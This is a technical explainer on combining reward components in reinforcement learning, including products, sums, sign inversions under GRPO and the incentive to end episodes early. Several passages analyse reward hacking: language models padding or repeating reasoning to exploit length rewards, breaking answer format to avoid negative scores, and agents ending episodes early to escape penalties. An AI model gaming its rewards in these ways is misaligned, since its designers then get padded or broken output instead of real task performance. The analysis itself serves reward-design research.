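The small constant ε keeps every factor above zero. Without it, a single zero would make the combined reward zero, regardless of progress on the other components. With ε at 0.001, for example, scores of (0, 0.5, 0.5) give 0.063 and scores of (0, 1, 1) give 0.1, so the agent still receives a higher reward for improving the other two components.

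The function *g* first combines the four motors into one smoothness score and one thrust score, and then combines those with the tracking score. Leaving out ε, a typical step might look like this:

| What happened | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation is 30 degrees per second off target on one axis | 30/300 = 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every motor command is 0.44 | 0.44 − 0.34 = 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every motor command has changed by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

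The total is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.865. No term can dominate the others by being very large, as Neuroflight's billion-point penalties could.

The formula has no explicit weights, but its exponents act as implicit ones: 1/3 for tracking and 1/12 (1/4 of 1/3) for the smoothness of a single motor. The chosen limit of 300 and target of 0.34 also affect the trade-offs. Mysore and colleagues report that every controller they trained this way could fly the real drone, and that products gave more consistent training than sums in most of their benchmark comparisons.

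El Mabsout and colleagues later extended the idea from the reward to the training objective:

$$J = \sqrt[4]{Q \cdot \frac{w_T}{w_T + L_T} \cdot \frac{w_S}{w_S + L_S} \cdot \frac{w_A}{w_A + A}}$$

*Q* is a critic's estimate of the return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $L_T$ penalises abrupt changes in output over time, and $L_S$ penalises different outputs for similar states. *A* is the size of the network's output before a final function squashes it into the allowed range. Each fraction is 1 when its penalty is zero, is 1/2 when the penalty equals its threshold *w*, and approaches zero as the penalty grows, so it never needs clipping.

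The slopes matter directly here because the underlying algorithm, DDPG, adjusts the policy by differentiating the objective. The term furthest below its potential can therefore have the largest effect on the policy. The rewards inside *Q* still add up over time as usual, and only the resulting estimate enters the product.

### Earlier products in statistics and economics

The RE+AL formula closely resembles one from industrial statistics. Derringer and Suich (1980), in *Simultaneous Optimization of Several Response Variables*, wanted to choose ingredients for a tyre tread that had to do well on several measured properties. They converted each property into a "desirability" *d* between 0 and 1. For a property that should be high, *d* is 0 at or below a minimum acceptable value *L*, 1 at or above a target *T*, and in between

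$$d = \left(\frac{y - L}{T - L}\right)^s$$

where *y* is the measured value and *s* sets the shape of the curve. The overall desirability is the geometric mean of the separate ones. RE+AL's tracking score is the mirror image of this formula for a quantity that should be low, with a target of 0, a limit of 300 and *s* = 1. Derringer and Suich added no ε, so one unacceptable property makes the whole product unacceptable. That suits a manufacturer choosing among finished recipes better than an agent that has to learn its way up from zero.

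Keeney (1974) asked in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* when a person's preferences actually justify multiplication. His main condition is utility independence. Speed is utility independent of comfort if a person's choices between gambles on speed stay the same at every fixed level of comfort. With two attributes, each utility independent of the other, and utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the overall utility must have the form

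$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\, u_1 u_2$$

The constant $k_1$ is the utility of having the best level of attribute 1 and the worst level of attribute 2, and $k_2$ is the reverse. If they add up to 1, the product term vanishes and leaves a weighted sum. If both are zero, only the product remains. For three or more attributes, Keeney also used preferential independence, which requires that trade-offs between a pair of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. The general form is then either a weighted sum or

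$$1 + k u = \prod_i (1 + k k_i u_i)$$

where *k* is a constant fixed by the $k_i$.

A pure product is thus an extreme case even within Keeney's multiplicative family. A designer who chooses it accepts that the best score on one component is worthless if another is at its worst. Speed may be worthless if a car crashes, but brevity still has value in a wrong answer, since the designer prefers the short wrong answer C to D.

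Economists also have a product that treats components as the interests of different people. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash considered two people who can agree on a deal or walk away. He selected the deal that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

where $u_i$ is person *i*'s utility from the deal and $d_i$ is their utility from walking away. Nash derived this rule from four requirements:

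- No other deal can make one person better off without making the other worse off.
- People in symmetrical positions gain equally.
- Removing deals that nobody would have chosen does not change the result.
- Changing the zero point or scale of a person's utility does not change the result.

The last requirement is the product's scale invariance. Adding a constant is also harmless here, because it changes $u_i$ and $d_i$ equally and leaves their difference the same. A reward component has no reference point like $d_i$ unless the designer chooses one.

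Nash's utilities are expected values, so his rule averages each reward before multiplying. Under this rule, a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 0.25, the same as the alternating policy, and beats a guaranteed (0.4, 0.4), which scores 0.16. RE+AL multiplies the rewards at each step, so it would choose the guaranteed (0.4, 0.4), because both outcomes of the coin flip score 0.

### Was RE+AL the first?

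Mysore and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to propose multiplicative rewards as a deliberate design choice for better reinforcement learning. Earlier work in reinforcement learning refutes this claim. The sources from statistics and economics do not, because none of them involves training an agent.

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, presented a set of simulated control tasks with a function called tolerance. It returns 1 if a quantity lies within chosen bounds and, if the designer sets a margin, falls off smoothly outside them. They noted that both averaging and multiplying such terms keep the reward between 0 and 1, which makes rewards easier to design. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) gives a reward of this kind for a one-legged hopper:

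$$r = \text{tolerance}(\text{height} \geq 0.7) \times \text{tolerance}(\text{speed} \geq 2)$$

The height term has no margin, so it acts as a gate, and the reward is 0 at any speed if the torso drops below 0.7. The speed term rises steadily to 1 at the target speed of 2, so an upright hopper moving at half that speed gets a reward of 0.5. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly describes the reward for a walking task as roughly height times speed.

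The Control Suite shows that multiplication was a known option by January 2018, but Tassa and colleagues did not argue that it trains better agents. Researchers in character animation did. Park and colleagues (2019) trained simulated human figures to follow a stream of predicted movements, in a paper published in November 2019. Their reward multiplies four scores for matching joint angles, joint velocities, the positions of the feet and the centre of mass:

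$$r = e^{-E_q/\sigma_q^2} \cdot e^{-E_v/\sigma_v^2} \cdot e^{-E_e/\sigma_e^2} \cdot e^{-E_{com}/\sigma_{com}^2}$$

Each *E* is a squared error, and each σ sets how much error the score tolerates. Park and colleagues multiply the terms instead of adding them with individual weights, and call this "multiplicative composition". They found that multiplying produced more accurate controllers but took more computation. They credit a 2019 paper by Lee, Park and colleagues on muscle-driven human figures with the argument that a product gives a high reward only when all conditions hold at once.

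This was a deliberate choice, because adding such terms was common at the time. *SFV* (2018), which trained characters to copy movements from videos, added the same four kinds of score with weights of 0.65, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1. A character with its centre of mass far from the target but everything else perfect would earn about 0.9 under that sum and almost nothing under the product. Won and Lee's *Learning Body Shape Variation in Physics-based Characters* (2019), published in the same journal issue as Park and colleagues' paper, also added its exponential scores.

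The contrast between the two rules is smaller than it looks, because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{E_q}{\sigma_q^2} - \frac{E_v}{\sigma_v^2} - \frac{E_e}{\sigma_e^2} - \frac{E_{com}}{\sigma_{com}^2}\right)$$

Park and colleagues dropped the weights in front of the scores, but the 1/σ² inside each score still acts as a weight. At any single step, their reward therefore ranks poses exactly as a sum of squared errors weighted by 1/σ² would. The two differ once rewards are added up over time, because the exponential gives all very bad steps nearly the same reward. Raising the weighted error from 5 to 10 lowers the reward by less than 0.01, whereas subtracting the error directly would lower it by 5. *OstrichRL* (2021), a simulation of a running ostrich, uses the same kind of product, and its reward decays towards zero if any one component strays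 too far from the recorded motion.

RE+AL is therefore wrong to claim that it was first, since earlier work predates it by more than a year. But Mysore and colleagues appear to have gone further than Park and colleagues in arguing that products should generally replace sums, and they tested the idea on several standard tasks and algorithms.

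## How negative factors invert the ordering

RE+AL and the character-animation rewards multiply scores that lie between 0 and 1. Many other rewards can be negative, such as a correctness score of −1 for a wrong answer or a penalty for using too much power. If one factor in a product is negative, improving another can lower the total.

### The sign condition

The slope of a product with respect to one factor $r_i$ is the product of the other factors, here called $P_i$. If $r_i$ rises from *a* to *b* while the others stay fixed, the total changes by

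$$bP_i - aP_i = (b - a)P_i$$

Since *b* is larger than *a*, this change has the same sign as $P_i$, the product of the remaining factors. Increasing $r_i$ therefore raises the total if $P_i$ is positive, leaves it unchanged if $P_i$ is zero and lowers it if $P_i$ is negative. $P_i$ is negative when none of the remaining factors is zero and an odd number of them are negative.

With two factors, there are four cases:

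| x | y | Total xy | Effect of raising x | Effect of raising y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | total rises | total rises |
| positive | negative | negative | total falls | total rises |
| negative | positive | negative | total rises | total falls |
| negative | negative | positive | total falls | total falls |

The third row is the most common case in practice. A designer multiplies a base score that can be negative by a factor between 0 and 1. Although the factor is never negative, raising it lowers the product when the base score is negative.

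When three factors are all negative, raising one of them slightly raises their product. For example, the factors (−1, −1, −1) give −1, and raising one of them to −0.5 gives −0.5. Larger changes can have the opposite effect. Raising one factor to +1 gives a product of +1, but then raising a second to +1 lowers it back to −1. If every factor can be positive or negative, there will always be some improvements that lower the product.

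Changing the weights doesn't help, because multiplying a component by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. With a geometric mean of two components, most programs will return an error or an invalid value when exactly one component is negative, since the square root of a negative product is not a real number. When both are negative, their product is positive and the program gives no error.

### A discount on a negative score

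Multiplying the +1/−1 correctness score by the concision factor gives these totals for the four answers:

| Answer | Correctness | Concision | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1.26 |
| B (correct, long) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.63 |
| C (wrong, short) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.26 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.63 |

D now scores higher than C, which inverts the intended ordering. The designer meant the factor of 0.5 to penalize length. It lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.5, but it raises the reward for a wrong answer by 0.5 because it halves the penalty.

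Multiplying by a bonus also inverts the ordering when the base reward is negative. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, a factor of 1.5 for clear layout changes these scores to 1.5 and −1.5, so a clearly laid out wrong answer scores worse than a messy one.

How much this matters depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it answers correctly with probability *p*, whatever the length of the answer. With a concision factor of *f*, its expected total is

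$$pf - (1 - p)f = (2p - 1)f$$

When *p*, the chance of a correct answer, is above 0.5, a short answer (high *f*) gives the highest expected reward. Below 0.5, a long answer (low *f*) does. At *p* = 0.2, for example, short answers average −0.6 and long ones −0.3. The reward therefore encourages brevity on easy questions and padding on hard ones. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, the expected reward would be *pf*, and padding would never increase it.

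A discount lowers a positive score, as intended. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) scores a language model's reasoning by multiplying a positive measure of useful steps by one factor for each of four kinds of low-value step. Each factor is 1 minus a constant times the share of steps of that kind. The constants are below 1, so every factor is above 0 and at most 1. If 40% of the steps are of one kind and the constant is 0.5, that factor reduces the total by 20%.

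### Two penalties that cancel

Suppose the designer scores a long answer −1 instead of 0.5.

| Answer | Correctness | Concision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B (correct, long) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C (wrong, short) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The total measures only whether the two scores agree, so D, the worst answer, ties with A, the best. GRPO gives both an advantage of +1, so training makes them more likely to the same degree. D also gets a higher total than B, which is just as long but correct.

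The problem remains with more components. If each component scores +1 for success and −1 for failure, the product is +1 whenever the number of failures is even. With four components, an answer that fails all four gets +1, the same as a perfect answer, while an answer that fails only one gets −1.

Two negative scores multiply to a positive product, which grows as the penalties get larger. Scores of (2, 2) multiply to 4, while scores of (−3, −3) multiply to 9. If the scores have no lower limit, the agent can raise its combined reward indefinitely by getting worse at both tasks.

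This argument comes from algebra, not from a training run. A designer who writes −1 into both scores would probably spot the mistake quickly. The mistake is easier to miss when the code standardises each component before multiplying, because every below-average score then becomes negative.

### A gate that rewards failure

A gate multiplies the rest of the reward by 0 when the agent fails some requirement. For example, a designer might set the gate to 0 for malformed answers, which a program can't read. If a valid answer is worth −0.3, it keeps that score. A malformed answer gets 0 however bad its content, so it scores higher than the valid one, even though the designer added the gate to make malformed answers score lowest.

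The model does better by breaking the format on any question where it is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a valid answer scores +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and the model has a 35% chance of being right. Its expected score for a valid answer is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3, while breaking the format always scores 0.

GRPO would reinforce this inversion. If a group contains three valid answers with a reward of −0.3 each and one malformed answer with a reward of 0, the malformed answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the valid ones get −0.58 each.

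The hopper reward, which gates speed by torso height, avoids the problem because its speed term is never negative, so a fallen hopper never outscores an upright one. In general, failing a gate is the worst outcome only if no behaviour that passes it can score below 0.

The same numbers would be reasonable if the gate instead closed when the model said it didn't know the answer. Not answering would then score 0, between +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model would do best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, which many designers would want.

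### Penalties that shrink during a violation

The negative number can also be a term in a sum that is later multiplied by another factor. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The robot must walk across rough ground in lunar gravity and move its gripper to a target position and angle, while staying within limits on joint torque, walking speed and other quantities.

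To enforce the limits, they use a method that Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations". When the robot breaks a limit, the method removes part of its reward, as though the episode had ended with some probability δ. The robot keeps moving, and only the reward changes. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{t' \le t} (1 - \delta_{t'})\right) r_t$$

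A violation therefore shrinks the reward at that step and at every later step. The probability δ depends on how badly the robot breaks its limits:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \cdot \text{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}, 0, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit *i*, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest violation of that limit. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The constant $p_i^{\max}$ is 1 for hard constraints, such as a ban on falling over. For soft constraints it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Because the formula takes a maximum, only the worst violation counts. If that violation is a joint exceeding its torque limit by half the running maximum, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, then δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of its reward.

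Robot rewards usually also contain penalties for things like power use. Suppose the reward is $r^+ - \lambda\psi$, where $r^+$ is the task reward, ψ is the power used and λ is a weight. After a violation the robot receives

$$(1 - \delta)(r^+ - \lambda\psi) = (1 - \delta)r^+ - \lambda(1 - \delta)\psi$$

The factor meant to penalize constraint violations also reduces the penalty for power use. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this reduction comes at the worst time. Power rises with joint torque and speed, which the constraints limit, so the robot tends to violate a constraint when it is using a lot of power. In a hard violation, δ is 1 and the power penalty disappears.

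They conclude that the reward creates a local incentive to break the constraints. An example with made-up numbers shows that this is only partly right. A careful movement has a power penalty of 0.8, and an aggressive one has a power penalty of 0.9 and breaks a soft constraint with δ = 0.25.

| | Careful | Aggressive, δ = 0.25 | Hard violation, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power penalty after scaling | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0 |
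| Total if the task reward is 1 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Total if the task reward is 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0 |

The aggressive movement uses more power but receives a smaller penalty. Its total is still lower when the task reward is 1, because the factor removes more task reward than penalty. The ranking inverts only when the task reward is smaller than the penalty. At a single step, raising δ increases the total only if $r^+ - \lambda\psi$ is negative. That could easily happen early in training or far from the target, when the robot receives little task reward.

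Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid the problem by making every term non-negative. They replace the power penalty with the reward exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a constant. This reward is 1 at zero power and falls towards 0 as power rises. If μ is 1 and the task reward is 0.1, the careful movement gets 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, the aggressive one gets 0.75 × (0.1 + 0.41) = 0.38 and a hard violation gets 0. Breaking a constraint can now only reduce the total reward. But the robot still has no incentive to save power during a hard violation, because it gets 0 however much power it uses.

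They also write that the original method does not address this issue, which is a little unfair. Chane-Sane and colleagues explicitly assume non-negative rewards and say that this loses no generality for any reward with a lower bound, presumably because a designer can add a constant first. In their own experiments, they treat torque, joint speed and jerky motion as constraints instead of penalties. The published method is therefore safe, but a designer who adds it to an ordinary robot reward full of penalties can easily break the assumption.

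No experiment yet shows how much this inversion matters in training. When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues removed all the soft constraints, the share of time that the robot spent above its knee torque limit rose from 0.006% to 13.92%, which shows that the constraints work. But every policy in that comparison trained on non-negative rewards, so it didn't test the effect of penalties.

### Subtracting the group mean comes too late

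GRPO subtracts the group's mean total, but this can't repair an inversion, because it shifts every total by the same amount.

In the example where long answers get a discount, the totals are 1, 0.5, −1 and −0.5. Their mean is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. Adding 1 to every total gives 2, 1.5, 0 and 0.5, and D still ranks above C even though no total is negative any more. A shift can affect the ranking only if it is applied before the multiplication, when it can change the sign of a factor.

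Dividing by the standard deviation can strengthen the effect of an inversion. Suppose a group contains only C and D, with totals of −1 and −0.5. C gets an advantage of −1 and D gets +1, so training makes D, the long wrong answer, more likely.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) derives the general formula for the advantages in a group of two wrong answers with different lengths. If $r_1$ is the higher reward and $r_2$ the lower, the answer with the higher reward gets an advantage of $(r_1 - r_2)/(2\sigma)$, which is always positive. With two answers, $\sigma$ is half the gap between the rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1 even if the rewards differ by only 0.001.

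Subtracting a mean is meant to reduce noise, and on average it leaves the direction of training alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the proof in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A policy-gradient method multiplies each response's score by the gradient of the log of its probability π. If it subtracts a baseline *B* that does not depend on the response *o*, the average contribution of that baseline is

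$$E[B\,\nabla \log \pi(o)] = B \sum_o \nabla \pi(o) = B\,\nabla \sum_o \pi(o) = B\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The sum of all the probabilities is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The group mean includes each response's own score, so it depends slightly on that response, but this only shrinks the average update by a constant factor.

Scoring correctness 1/0 never produces a negative total, but subtracting the group mean gives wrong answers in a mixed group negative advantages. Multiplying those advantages by a discount again favours some wrong answers over others. Liu and colleagues found this problem in the original GRPO formula, which divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. Suppose right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones have −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then gets −0.01 per token and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.001, so the longer wrong answer is penalised less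 per token.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +0.01 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 |

The long wrong answer gets a much smaller penalty than the short one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) proves the same point with an inequality, which holds because dividing a negative advantage by a larger number brings it closer to zero.

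To see whether this affects training, Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and with a version that divides by neither length nor the standard deviation. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the rewards had stopped improving much. The modified version produced substantially shorter wrong answers. Removing the division by length is the more likely cause of this difference, because only that division treats long and short answers to the same question differently.

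Other researchers disagree about how large the effect is. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when one small model was trained with GRPO. That fits the explanation, but it could also happen because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method, where right answers dominate the updates and responses become shorter.

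### Designs that want the asymmetry

Some designers want a factor to work in opposite directions for good and bad results. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a factor to make a language model explore more varied solutions. The method estimates the direction in which each response would change the model during training, and compares it with the directions of the other responses in its group, giving more weight to correct responses. A response gets a novelty score *v* near 1 if its direction is unlike the others' and near 0 if it is similar.

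The reward is then

$$\tilde{r} = r \times (1 + \lambda v)$$

where *r* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and λ is zero or more. With λ set to 1, the totals are:

| | Similar to the others, *v* = 0 | Novel, *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | +2 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −2 |

Novelty therefore raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. Liang and colleagues regard a wrong answer that resembles the right ones as a near miss, and one that resembles none of them as a sign that the model has gone badly wrong, so they want a larger penalty for the second kind. The bottom row would be an inversion if the designer wanted novelty for its own sake.

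The formula matches this aim only roughly. Liang and colleagues say that near misses get a penalty smaller than 1, but if *v* lies between 0 and 1, the factor, and therefore the penalty, is always at least 1. This does little harm, because GRPO uses only differences within the group and near misses still score better than other wrong answers. A more serious problem arises when every response in a group is wrong, because similarity is then measured against other wrong answers and the most typical mistake gets the smallest penalty.

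On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters trained with the method got 20.1% right on the first try, compared with 17.5% for the best alternative method and 10.0% for plain GRPO. These comparisons test the method as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain came from penalising novel mistakes more heavily.

The cosine length reward challenges the ranking of the four answers more directly. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They wanted right answers to score higher than wrong ones, short right answers higher than long right ones, and long wrong answers higher than short wrong ones. They included the last rule because they thought a model that is unlikely to be right should spend longer thinking.

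The reward moves smoothly from a starting value at length zero to an end value at the maximum length:

$$R(L) = r_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

In the main experiments, the reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the maximum length gets −10.

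| Share of maximum length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just below 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When Yeo and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for every correct answer regardless of length, the model's responses grew until they exceeded the context window, and accuracy fell. The cosine reward kept length and accuracy more stable and improved results on several benchmarks.

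It also created an incentive to pad responses. Suppose extra length does not affect accuracy and the model is right with probability *p*. Lengthening a very short response to just below the maximum loses 1 point if the answer is right and gains 10 points if it is wrong. The expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 10 − 11*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below about 91%.

Yeo and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. After enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The pressure to lengthen its reasoning was stronger when accuracy was low. They added a penalty for repeated phrases, which shortened the responses and improved performance.

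Later designers have used the idea with different results. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports that responses gradually lengthened under a cosine reward and suggests that the reasoning became more thorough. But the reward is higher for longer wrong answers, so growth in length alone is weak evidence of better reasoning. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) gives very short wrong answers −1 but limits the incentive to pad by not increasing the reward further once a response reaches a target length.

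There is also evidence for ignoring the length of wrong answers. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), rewarding brevity only in correct answers produced shorter responses and higher accuracy than rewarding it in all answers. The suggested explanation is that rewarding short wrong answers makes them look about as good as long correct ones. This counts against using the four-answer designer's preference for C over D as a training signal, but it doesn't support the opposite preference either.

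Yeo and colleagues prefer short answers when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong. Neither a weighted sum with positive weights nor a product of non-negative factors can express this preference. In the weighted sum, for example, greater concision always raises the total. Keeney's condition of utility independence rules out preferences that reverse in this way.

Multiplying a +1/−1 correctness score by a concision factor gives answers A, B, C and D totals of 1, 0.5, −1 and −0.5, which ranks them A, B, D, C. This ranking inverts the last two answers for a designer who prefers C to D, but it is the order Yeo and colleagues intend.

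## Negative totals and the incentive to end an episode early

In a task with many steps, the sign of the total matters even if the combining rule ranks every step correctly. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so ending it is worth 0 from then on. If continuing means collecting negative totals, the agent does better by ending the episode.

Suppose a walking robot gets a total reward of −0.2 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the episode ends if the robot falls over. The discounted sum of rewards for walking forever is −0.2/(1 − 0.99) = −20. Falling over immediately gives 0, so training favours falling. If the total reward were +0.2 per step, walking forever would give +20, and the robot would lose all of it by falling immediately.

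Sums produce negative rewards as easily as products do. A task reward of 0.5 minus penalties of 0.7 gives −0.2, and so does a score of −0.4 times a factor of 0.5. Even if a sum ranks every step correctly, it can rank whole episodes in the wrong order. If smooth walking gets −0.2 per step and stumbling gets −0.5, an agent that ends the episode by falling immediately gets a higher total than one that keeps walking, smoothly or not.

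The incentive can persist even when better rewards lie ahead. Suppose the robot gets −0.2 per step while it crosses rough ground and +0.2 per step forever after that. If the crossing takes 69 steps or more, discounting shrinks the later rewards so much that falling at the start is still better.

A one-off penalty for falling helps only if it is large enough. With a penalty of −10 and a discount factor of 0.99, falling still gives a higher return than walking forever whenever the total reward is below −0.1 per step, because a reward of −0.1 at every step has a discounted sum of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10.

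Negative totals are harmless if the agent cannot affect when the episode ends. They are useful if the only way to end it is to succeed, as in the maze example. They also create no incentive to stop early for a language model that gets a single score per response, because there are no later scores to avoid.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this result for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. Death is the worst possible outcome for the agent if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. In the second case, the agent takes any action certain to cause its death. The paper suggests that designers could use the negative range as a tripwire that makes an agent shut itself down if it becomes dangerously intelligent.

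The same incentive may have affected the training of a robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). The arm had to reach a goal without hitting pillars, and most of its reward terms were negative, including a penalty for distance from the goal and a constant penalty per step. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without an extra penalty for approaching pillars ended up with a 100% collision rate. The researchers then let episodes continue after collisions.

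Crashing early would have spared the arm many steps of negative reward, which could explain the collapse. But the extra penalty made the totals even lower, and the paper reports no collapse with it. The penalty may have helped by penalizing the arm as it approached a pillar. The paper describes the collapse only as a failure to learn, so this is weak evidence that an incentive to end episodes early caused it.

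Penalties can also distort timing when the length of an episode is fixed. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to be at a target during the last second of a six-second episode. Walking brought penalties, including for torque and abrupt movements, and discounting reduced the weight of later penalties. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. To counter this, they added a small penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

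### Positive rewards that prolong the episode

If every total is positive, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, as in the maze with a bonus per step. This incentive suits a robot that should stay upright, but not one that should finish a job quickly.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies both biases in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs a number *D* between 0 and 1, which is higher for actions that look like the expert's, and the agent's reward depends on *D*. Two common rewards are −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative, and log *D*, which is never positive.

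Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Under the positive reward, a fully trained discriminator gives about 0.30 for moving from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back, which the expert never does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

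| Path | Discounted rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.30 + 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Loop | 0.30 + 0 + 0.29 + 0.46 | 1.06 |

The loop has a higher return because it collects the first reward twice and reaches the goal only slightly later. With these rewards, the direct path would have the higher return only if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

In an experiment with a simulated one-legged hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent got the same positive reward for every action, so it could increase its total only by staying upright longer. It still scored around 1,000 on the environment's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's score. Good results on a task like this are therefore weak evidence that the learned reward captures what the expert was doing.

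On a robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

A reward that can take either sign can still encourage agents to end an episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues also examined log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is positive when *D* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. At the start of training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

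They solve this by adding an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for being in that state, so the end of an episode is no longer treated as worth 0. Ending becomes attractive if the expert's episodes end at the goal, and unattractive if the expert stays upright while the agent falls. With this change, the robot arm learned the task quickly. The method needs expert demonstrations, though, so a designer who writes the reward by hand has to set the value of ending in some other way.

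### Multiplying by an exponential penalty

One way to keep every total positive is to turn the penalties into a multiplier. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands in a variety of gaits. They penalised joint torque, foot slip, collisions and many other quantities, and worried that these penalties might overwhelm the task reward and make the robot abandon its task or end the episode early. Their total is

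$$R = r_{\text{task}} \cdot \exp(c\, r_{\text{aux}})$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the sum of the positive rewards for following the commands, $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the sum of the negative penalties, and *c* is 0.02. The exponential is 1 when there are no penalties and falls towards 0 as they grow. The table compares this form with the sum $r_{\text{task}} + 0.02\, r_{\text{aux}}$, using made-up values.

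| Task reward | Penalties | Sum | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −60 | −0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | −200 | −3.5 | 0.009 |
| 0 | −60 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 0 | −200 | −4 | 0 |

In the second row, walking for ever at a discount factor of 0.99 has a return of −70 under the sum and about +15 under the exponential form, so the robot has an incentive to fall only under the sum.

This product is safe because neither factor can be negative, so neither following the commands better nor reducing the penalties can lower the total.

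But penalties have no effect when the task reward is zero, as the last two rows show. A robot that is stuck on its back and making no progress gets zero reward whether or not it thrashes its legs, whereas the sum would still penalise the thrashing. The task reward in *Walk These Ways* is also built from exponentials, so it never reaches exactly zero, but it can get close enough that the penalties hardly matter.

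Very large penalties leave the task reward with little effect on the total. At a penalty of −200, raising the task reward from 0 to 1 adds only 0.018 to the total. This could slow learning early in training, when a robot tends to move badly.

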